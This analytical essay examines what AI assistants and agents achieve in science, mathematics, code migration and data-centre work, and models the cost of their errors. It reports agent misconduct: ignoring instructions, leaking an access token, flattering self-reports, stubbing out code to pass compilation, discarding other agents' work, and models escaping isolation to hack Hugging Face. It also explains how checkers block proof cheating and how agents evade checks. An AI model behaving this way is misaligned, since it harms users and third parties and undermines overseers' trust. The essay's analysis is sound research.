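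Laboratories usually run several projects at once, so the gain depends on what is scarce. If a microscope is already booked day and night, finishing the analysis sooner does not free it, and the laboratory will complete no more experiments a year than before. But if scientists' time is scarce, they can use the hours they save on writing for bench work.

Survey results are consistent with this. In Google's survey, about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards work such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey had no comparison group, so some of this may have other causes, such as tighter budgets. In OpenAI's survey, 智东西 reports, 31% of the mathematicians and statisticians thought AI could bring about within three years a discovery that would otherwise take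 ten, but only 10% of the engineers did. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, whereas engineers often have to build something. In spring 2026, the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group, surveyed 300 industry leaders. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% in the laboratory.

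A bigger backlog of ideas is useful only if someone can pick out the good ones. Suppose a laboratory can test four hypotheses a month, one idea in ten is right, and AI doubles the supply from five ideas a month to ten. If the laboratory picks at random, it will still find 0.4 correct ideas a month, and the backlog will grow by six a month instead of one. If it could rank the ideas perfectly, it would test every correct one, and its discoveries would double from 0.5 to one a month. An assistant that is honest about which of its suggestions are weak could therefore be worth more to this laboratory than one that produces suggestions faster. Scientists seem to expect less from better ideas than from faster work. When respondents to OpenAI's survey explained why AI would accelerate discovery, 52% of their reasons concerned finishing research tasks faster, and 23% concerned finding more promising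 questions.

AI agents that work without a scientist at each step will add to the supply of ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate all these ideas.

Robots could take on some of the experimental work, but so far they do a limited range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that robots mostly do chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes experimental validation as costly and slow, and notes that the clearest breakthroughs with AI have tended to come in fields that already had good data,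 such as structural biology and materials science.

An assistant might still help with laboratory work by explaining a protocol or working out why an experiment failed. The best test of this is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 language models or only ordinary internet resources. The trial was prompted by the worry that models might give untrained people dangerous skills, so the tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic material.

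The trial's primary outcome was completing the whole sequence of core tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so in the group with language models and about five (6.6%) in the other group, which was not a significant difference. With so few people finishing, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this outcome. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

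This is compatible with the seven hours a week that the scientists report saving, because they mostly ask for help with reading, writing and code. It also doesn't show how useful an assistant is to an experienced biologist, who already knows most of the protocol but is much better at spotting a bad suggestion.

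## What AI agents achieve when they do research themselves

A research agent takes a question and does the rest of the work itself, from planning the experiments to writing the paper, whereas a scientist who uses an assistant still runs the project and asks for help with parts of it. The agent can make a mistake early on that nobody notices until the end of the project.

### One project from question to paper

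*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* documents two such projects in detail. The researchers gave an agent the central question of an unpublished AI paper, then asked an author of that paper to grade the result like a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the paper was not public, the agent could not have looked up the answer or learned it in training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had rented chips for experiments, $3,000 to spend on the model, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

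One agent had to design a warning system for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The system should detect when new data no longer resemble the data the model can handle. This run shows how failing to follow the user's intent does different damage at each stage of research.

The researchers supplied the question, but the agent changed it. After its early designs for a warning system failed, it argued that no such system could exist and wrote a paper saying so. A mistake in the question matters because an agent can do every later step competently and still answer something nobody asked. Careful wording doesn't always prevent this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a different agent that worked on a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the statement under one reading of the word and proved it under another, while a third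 reading remains open.

An agent then has to plan how to divide up its time and money. One agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The researchers had set rules for how long both agents should explore before settling on an approach, but both acknowledged the rules and later ignored them. This wastes the budget, and readers of the finished paper may not learn that a promising approach never got a fair test.

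The agent fixed four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing, which is what a user would want. But when the agent uses tools, its errors can reach beyond the project. In one of the two projects, it saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository.

The agent also has to check its results. Repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent examined the statistics and found an error. It handled criticism less well. AI reviewers rejected its drafts in ten successive rounds, and it responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool and cited its verdict in their final reports, so a user who relied on those reports would have thought better of the work than most of the reviews justified.

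In the write-up, the agent concluded from a few failed tests that no signal inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The paper was also over the conference's nine-page limit, so the organisers would have rejected it without review.

Some of these failures are hard to call misalignment. Agents on long projects have to condense their notes to fit a limited memory, and the researchers think the agents lost instructions that way. This kind of forgetting is a lack of ability, so better alignment training might not fix it.

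### Mathematics that a computer can check

Checking is most reliable in formal mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a programming language such as Lean. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used Lean to build a test drawn from the many hundreds of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Erdős problems vary greatly in difficulty, and that many had attracted little attention before AI solved them. Epoch therefore asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems, to pick the most significant and difficult ones. He chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. By his standard, a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

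Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The fixed conditions matter as much as the choice of problems, because AI companies tend to announce the problems their systems solve without saying how many they tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped.

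Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. The table combines all its successes.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

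The costs in the table exclude failed attempts. The main run cost roughly $20,000 for two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solved problems, or about $44,000 each. These figures can't establish whether the agents saved money, because nobody measured what the same solutions would have cost with mathematicians alone.

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example. If such a set has *n* members, how small can its largest member be? Doubling each time gives a largest member of half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had reduced this to about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the fraction could not be pushed all the way towards zero. Astra proved that it can: for any positive ε, however small, there are sets whose members are all at most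 *N*, where

$$N \le \varepsilon\, 2^{n}$$

The proof doesn't show how large *n* has to be for a given ε, although Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could probably determine this.

Astra first solved Problem 1 during the main run, but Epoch removed the solution from the score because it had actually cost $405. The company had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software had charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra planned its work around a budget display that showed too much money left.

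An agent rewarded for an accepted proof could cheat by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, adding the result as an assumption, or tampering with the checking software. Epoch's checker compares the statement with a trusted copy, permits only Lean's standard axioms, and verifies the whole proof again in a separate environment. A badly aligned agent could still waste $300, but it would have great difficulty getting a false proof accepted.

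In mathematics, a good checker can partly substitute for alignment. If two agents are equally good at mathematics but one is inclined to cheat, the honest one is worth more mainly because it wastes fewer attempts. The honest agent's advantage should be larger in fields where the only way to find a false result is to repeat the experiment.

Formal checking can also require a much longer proof. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that were too much work to formalise. The test also doesn't measure the ability to find good questions, which many mathematicians consider the harder part.

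### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each selected result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If all 4,000 attempts, including the failures, took that much computing, the total was equal to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per published family. The figure could be higher, since a model may work longest on the problems it fails to solve.

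About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 results, and the other 216 or so have only written arguments, which people have to check.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. The withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

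Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 2.4% of the manuscripts. This is weak evidence of the final error rate, because few people could have read many of the papers by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Even a low error rate would matter to anyone building on the work. If 5% of the unformalised results were wrong, someone who relied on five of them would have a 23% chance that at least one was false.

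A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs. But a mathematician who wants to learn the method will read the paper, whose argument Lean has not checked.

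It is also hard to establish how independently the model worked. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it has not published the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland would treat the claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. According to thezvi, the prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem and give a full solution even if the problem was "open". That could encourage a model to present an argument with a gap as a finished proof. Lean would reject such a proof, but a busy human reader might miss the gap.

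*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems on its list had been solved by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release. Bloom had chosen the problems before the release, so OpenAI could not have left out the ones its model failed to solve. I think this is better evidence of the model's ability than the total of 722, but it can't be compared directly with Astra's score because OpenAI did not publish the computing time for each problem.

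Much of the work of checking falls to people outside OpenAI. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician, Hector Pasten, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, which helps, but someone still has to follow the argument.

A separate project called First Proof gives an idea of how much work refereeing takes. Its organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 solutions without knowing who had written them. Each solution had two or three referees. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems had a solution that received at least one passing grade. This is strong evidence because the referees were independent and the problems were fixed in advance,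 but it took between 78 and 117 reviews. At a minimum of two reviews each, the 216 or so unformalised main results from OpenAI would need at least 432.

A correct proof may also take a long time to benefit anyone outside mathematics. One of OpenAI's results concerns faster multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers), an operation that accounts for much of the world's computing. A commentator quoted by thezvi says nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. Mathematicians already use AI for much more than autonomous proofs. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that in August 2026, 25% of preprints acknowledged using AI and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

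### Research that experts have to judge

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. The researchers who graded the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide whether the experiments answered the question and whether the answer was interesting. They rejected both papers. Nguyen gave 1 out of 6 to the paper about the warning system, and David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave 2 out of 6 to the one about the characters that language models adopt.

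The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their computing environments and produced complete papers. The study's designers had to step in only for one software fault in the agent program itself. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Both graders liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

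The agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. When the hypotheses failed, the agents gave them up too quickly and moved on to less ambitious claims. Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults as the human graders, but they listed serious objections beside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important.

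The researchers repeated the warning-system project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a dataset with real changes, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. It still ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new.

Better alignment would have fixed only some of these problems. If the first agent had followed every instruction, it would have kept to the page limit and spent longer exploring, and it might have found a better approach. But the graders objected mostly to its choice of experiments and its reasoning, and it could have got these just as wrong while trying its best to do what the researchers wanted. Its honesty did limit the harm, because the paper only took up some of its grader's time, when a false claim of success could have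 misled other researchers.

These results may not hold for research agents in general. The study covers two projects in one field. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the lead researchers are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design. The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, another case in which a safeguard reduces what a model can do for legitimate users.

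Other agents have done better in ordinary peer review. In 2025, Sakana's AI Scientist submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But this is weak evidence of reliable research ability. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Agents can also produce papers cheaply. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce that one without mentioning the others.

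### When agents do alignment research

Agents could also do research on alignment itself, and Africa's project produced a small example. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training a model only on the style of those answers did not have this effect. The paper still deserved rejection, but its graders thought a few findings like this one were relevant to their work.

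Agents have done better when alignment researchers can turn a question into a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which several agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed a limited human baseline. A program scored them on the strong model's performance, so the result shows that they can improve a given measure, but not that they would choose a good one or notice when it had stopped representing what people want.

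If such work succeeds, it could make later systems more valuable, including the agents that do the next round of alignment research. For example, a team with 100 hours a month for checking can use 20 results from its agents if each takes five hours to check. If some of those results lead to a training method that makes the next agents more reliable, each check might take four hours, and the team could use 25 results a month and reach the next improvement sooner. Most of the economic benefit would come from the checking time saved by companies that used the same method in their products.

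The process could also stall. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the team may lack the chips to test its ideas. Worse, an agent could find a method that raises the score without making the model more reliable. If the team trusted the score and cut its checking to four hours, it would use more results but miss more errors, and then train the next agents with the faulty method. Researchers can catch a false mathematical proof by checking it, but they have no comparable check for whether a model does what people intend.

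AI reviewers might help, but the shadow evaluations could not show whether they are good enough, because both papers they reviewed were bad. The reviewers rarely praised either paper, but they would also have to be tested on good papers to show that they can tell good research from bad.

A convincing test of the feedback would compare two versions of one model on real work. One would be trained with a method agents developed and the other with the best method from human researchers, at the same total cost. Researchers would record how long the work took to check and the errors found later. Other evaluators would look for failures the agents had never trained against. Showing that the gains compound would also require the more reliable model to do better alignment research in the next round.

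In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. This comes close to the start of the process described above. The claim is about how quickly OpenAI made the smaller model, not whether Sol's help made it more reliable, which would matter more to its users. The smaller model's 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

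## AI agents in software, computing and physical infrastructure

An agent that rewrites a company's software or adjusts a machine can interrupt a service while people are using it, whereas a research agent's mistake usually ends up in a paper, where someone may still catch it. The risk depends on what the agent is allowed to do and which checks its changes must pass before they take effect.

### Moving old code to new foundations

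Companies sometimes have to make the same change throughout a large body of old code, a task programmers call a migration. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and Nikolov, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three Google developers carried out over twelve months. They submitted 595 code changes, and a language model generated 74% of them. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations done by hand.

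*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes how engineers and AI shared the work of replacing 32-bit identification numbers, which run out at about 2.1 billion, with 64-bit ones. An engineer chose a number to replace and listed the files that might use it. The AI tool then edited the files on its own and sent engineers only code that passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks of small parts of a program. Engineers reviewed the changes before adding them to the code base. They estimated that using the tool halved the total time, including review.

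Both estimates come from the people who did the work, and developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. The tool could also update the unit tests to match its changes, so passing them was weaker evidence than passing fixed tests would have been.

A more ambitious migration took place in May 2026, when Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for building and running JavaScript applications, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and has worked for Anthropic since the company bought it in December 2025. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they do it twice, it can crash. The compiler for Rust, the language Bun was rewritten in, rejects many of these mistakes.

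Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and ran about 64 agents at once at the peak. He first spent three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files. The agents then translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. The first full version took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked yet. Most of the remaining time went to fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then getting the code to pass Bun's test suite.

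That suite makes more than a million checks. It is written in a language that Bun runs, so it could test the Rust version as it had tested the Zig one. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped any.

The model use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, but says the team would never have spent that year and would realistically have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. The benefit of the port is therefore better software rather than saved salaries. The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests. However, the port also took Sumner's own time and 11 rounds of security review after the merge, and it caused 19 known regressions, in which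 something that had worked before broke.

Sumner and his colleagues measured these gains themselves, but the port is in routine use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy.

A million checks did not catch all of the agents' unfinished work. The translated code still contained a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Every test passed, but some users' projects then hit the limit.

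The agents also took a shortcut that resembles reward hacking. When Sumner asked them to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. He noticed that they wrote long comments to justify such workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours. The test suite would probably have exposed most of the empty functions anyway, so the shortcut wasted some time but did little other harm.

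### Running data centres

Google's scheduling system, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a job takes the last free processor on a machine that still has spare memory, that memory goes to waste. Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to look for a better rule for placing jobs. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. For this task, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres based on historical workloads, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve*.

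Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the winning rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and that by May 2025 it had been in routine operation for over a year. In a fleet of a million machines, this would be equivalent to adding 7,000. Google made the measurement itself. AlphaEvolve does not control the data centres, and the rule it found is a short piece of readable code that engineers can inspect, test and remove. The company therefore needs to trust the simulator and its own engineers far more than the model's intentions.

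AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. This calculation must have taken up about 5% of the training time, according to the formula for partial speed-ups given earlier.

Google has since extended the system to other parts of its infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 20% reduction in the data that the Spanner database writes to storage for each unit submitted to it. It also reports that AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data) in two days, when similar work had previously taken months. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% and saved over 15,000 kilometres a year. If both figures describe the same routes, those routes totalled only about 145,000 kilometres a year, roughly what one or two long-distance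 lorries cover.

*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveyed similar systems from many research groups and separated simulated results from deployed ones. Among the studies of scheduling and allocating computing work, only the one on AlphaEvolve reported use in production. The table gives some of the results.

| Where measured | System and task | Gain | Compared with |
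|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Glia, sending requests to servers | Average completion time 2.2 times lower | Always choosing the least busy server |
| Test cluster | Autopoiesis, scheduling a model service | 1.79 times as fast | SpotServe, an earlier system |
| Test cluster | OptiCo, choosing settings for training | 1.02 times as efficient | The best settings chosen by experts |
| Routine operation | AlphaEvolve, placing jobs | 0.7% of computing recovered | The rule it replaced |

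The gains get smaller further down the table, partly because simulators can overestimate gains and partly because the baselines get stronger. An expert's best settings are harder to beat than a simple rule. A small percentage gain across a worldwide fleet can still be worth far more than a large percentage gain on four chips.

One of the surveyed studies measured separately how much an agent and its scoring program contributed. The agent, Primus, chose how to divide the training of a model among many chips, and the scoring program predicted how fast each choice would run. A more accurate scoring program raised the predicted speed by 36%, while replacing a general coding agent with Primus raised it by 10%. When the scoring program was less accurate, an exhaustive search of 530 settings with no language model had a predicted gain of 8.6%, compared with 2.3% for the agent.

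Good scoring programs take a lot of human work, which the reported savings often leave out. OptiCo spent 26 cents on model use to find its settings, but Shen and colleagues point out that such figures exclude the cost of building the scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The search may then take two days. If the constraints and scores omit something people want, the search can exploit the gap, and several of the surveyed studies reported reward hacking.

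Google has also been cautious with AI that makes decisions inside a running system. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a scheduling model, not a language-model agent, that in simulations reduced how often running programs had to be moved between machines by about 4.5%. Google built the model into Borg, its cluster manager, and tested it as strictly as the rest of the scheduler. Such models usually run on separate servers, but Borg would have both managed those servers and depended on them, so a failure in one could have brought down the other.

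Shen and colleagues discuss HyperLoad, a language model that forecasts how much cooling a data centre will need. They note that a better forecast saves energy only if whatever controls the cooling equipment makes good use of it.

### Finding the cause of an outage

A fault in a cloud service can spread through many connected components, so engineers may see dozens of alarms and have to work out which came first. An agent can read the alarms and logs and suggest a cause. In most of the systems that Shen and colleagues reviewed, the agent only suggests a cause, and an engineer decides what to do. One system, TSGuard, learns from records of engineers' past on-call work and has diagnosed real incidents in production AI systems. For AI clusters, Shen and colleagues found tests of diagnosis on production incidents but no tests of the repairs that should follow, so how much downtime agents save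 can't be determined from this evidence.

Checking a diagnosis is much harder than checking a scheduling rule, because it may be impossible to score a diagnosis until someone has tried the repair. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases based on incident reports, gives an example in which users could not upload files. The model's diagnosis was a generic fault in the "backend service, API, or database", but the real cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic among servers. The answer still scored highly on the automatic metrics because it described the symptoms correctly and shared many words with the right answer.

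A plausible but wrong diagnosis can be worse than none during an outage. Suppose an agent's diagnosis is right 60% of the time, and that a right one saves engineers 40 minutes while a wrong one wastes 30 minutes by sending them to the wrong place. The average saving is 12 minutes. If the agent made its uncertainty clear enough for engineers to drop a wrong diagnosis after five minutes, the average saving would rise to 22 minutes at the same accuracy.

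Agents can also be wrong about whether they have finished. On DeployBench, a test in which agents install published research software, the best agent completed 51% of the tasks. Shen and colleagues report that in more than half of the failures, the agent stopped before the software worked. An engineer who relied on such an agent's report would discover the fault only when someone tried to use the system.

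### Particle accelerators and power grids

The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays for experiments in materials science, chemistry and biology. Its control system has more than 230,000 readings and settings, and an unusual test can take several hours to program. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) connected a language-model agent to the machine while it was in service.

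In a demonstration by Hellert and colleagues, a user asked the agent to move a set of magnets through the range of positions they had held over the previous three days and measure how the size of the beam changed. The agent looked up the old positions, wrote a plan and a program, moved the magnets and plotted the results. Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. This was a single demonstration, and the agent's developers estimated the time for the manual work themselves. The measurements still took about an hour, so if preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would be nearly six times as fast.

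The agent could analyse data freely, but an operator had to approve every command that changed the machine. Approving commands is a small burden compared with the loss it can prevent. An interruption to the beam lasts at least half an hour and affects more than 40 experimental stations. If 40 stations were in use, they would lose at least 20 hours of experiments in total, four times the five hours of preparation in the example. An operator could also notice that the agent had misunderstood a request, whereas a limit on the magnets' range would not stop a wrong movement within that range.

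An agent's errors do less harm in simulation than on real equipment. *Brilliance* (2026) presents an agent that designs new light sources and adjusts computer models of existing ones. The agent runs its programs on a simulation engine, so a bad design wastes computing time but doesn't interrupt anyone's experiment.

Grid operators have to decide how much power each generator should produce so that supply meets demand without overloading the lines. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a model that proposes these plans, and by the company's own measurement, the share of cases in which the model found a workable plan rose from 14% to over 88%. The test applied a trained model to a mathematical problem and did not measure savings on an operating grid. Software can check a plan against the physical limits before anyone uses it, so the remaining failures mostly mean extra computing. But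 a workable plan may not be the cheapest one, and the check can be wrong if the data about the grid is wrong.

### When a test can replace good intentions

As in mathematics, the value of alignment depends on how much of an agent's bad work gets past the checks, but here it also depends on how much damage that work then does. Let *q* be the chance that an action goes against the operator's intentions, and *c* the share of such actions that a check stops in time. If a stopped action wastes *w* and one that gets through costs *L*, the expected loss per action is

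$$q\,[\,c\,w + (1-c)\,L\,]$$

Suppose a tenth of the scheduling rules an agent proposes exploit a flaw in the scoring program. Further tests stop 99.9% of these at a cost of $1 each, and each one that gets through costs $1,000 before engineers remove it. The expected loss is 20 cents per proposal. Now suppose a second agent has direct access to a company's live systems, and one in 1,000 of its actions goes against its operator's intentions. Checks stop half of these, and each of the others costs $1 million. The expected loss is $500 per action. Better training that halved *q*, the rate of misbehavior, would be worth 10 cents per proposal for the first agent and $250 per action for the second, although the second already misbehaves far less often.

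A company can reduce the loss by improving the check or by making actions easier to undo. During the Bun port, some agents ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, which interfered with other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands and restarted the process. He lost little because this happened about two minutes into the run, on a separate copy of the code. On a live database without a backup, a similar mistake could have destroyed customers' records.

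The calculation is less reliable if the agent works against the check. A check may stop 99% of accidental errors, but an agent that looks for ways around it will make its errors where the check is weak. A value of *c* measured on accidental errors is then a poor predictor of how well the check will work against that agent.

### The cost of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests of its models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's own research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user had asked them to do this, and it did not serve the goals of the tests.

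OpenAI could have limited the damage by acting sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

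Much of the cost was skilled people's time. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to establish what the models had done on its own network and at Hugging Face. It also asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the two organisations' analysis ran to 91 pages for only seven days of events, and that OpenAI's own account took another 37.

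The repairs listed in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* will keep costing money. They are stronger network protections, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring of the models' reasoning, and changes to alignment training. Pauses in training after this and later incidents added to the cost by delaying new models.

Some of the costs were externalities. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion that came from another company's tests, and Axios reports that the agents also reached other outside systems. Comparing OpenAI's gains from its agents with only its own losses would leave out these costs.

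It is hard to say how much of the loss better alignment would have prevented. Models that kept to their assigned tasks would have avoided all of it, but better barriers might have done so too. OpenAI argues in its report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the company could have prevented much of the damage by running a safeguard it already had, though this would have required some extra computing and might have made the tests less realistic. But OpenAI made this assessment of its own safeguards after the event, and the models had already got past other controls that the company expected to hold.

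## From time saved on a task to economic growth

An employer deciding whether to give a task to an agent has to weigh the time saved against the cost of the agent's errors, and can do so with a short formula. Economists add up such savings across tasks to estimate how much AI could add to a whole economy, and errors reduce that total too.

### What handing over one task saves

Suppose a task takes *H* hours by hand. A user gives it to an agent and spends *c* hours writing the instructions and checking the result, whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. With probability *u* it fails and nobody notices, which later does damage worth *D* hours. In all other cases the user notices the failure and does the task by hand. The expected saving is the time by hand minus the expected time with the agent:

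$$H - \left[\,c + (1-p-u)H + uD\,\right] = (p+u)H - c - uD$$

Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of succeeding at a task that would take the user four hours, and a 5% chance of an undetected failure that does damage equal to 10 hours of work. If instructing the system and checking its output take half an hour, the expected saving is 1.6 hours. If they take two hours, the saving is 0.1 hours, and the user might as well do the task by hand.

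Undetected failures count as a benefit in the first term, because nobody spends four hours redoing the work. A study that recorded only working hours would therefore show a saving of 2.1 hours in the first case and leave out the half-hour of expected damage.

Better alignment could improve any of the four quantities. The table starts from the saving of 1.6 hours and changes one quantity at a time.

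| What a better-aligned agent might do | Change | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Keep closer to the request | *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.0 hours |
| Report every failure the user would have missed | *u* falls from 0.05 to 0 | 1.9 hours |
| Make fewer unrequested changes to check | *c* falls from 30 to 15 minutes | 1.85 hours |
| Stay within the files it was given | *D* falls from 10 hours to 5 | 1.85 hours |

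Greater capability or good backups could bring some of the same improvements. How much each improvement matters depends on the task. If an undetected failure set the user back 100 hours instead of 10, they would lose 2.9 hours on average by using the agent. Without undetected failures, they would save 1.9 hours on average, even if the agent succeeded no more often.

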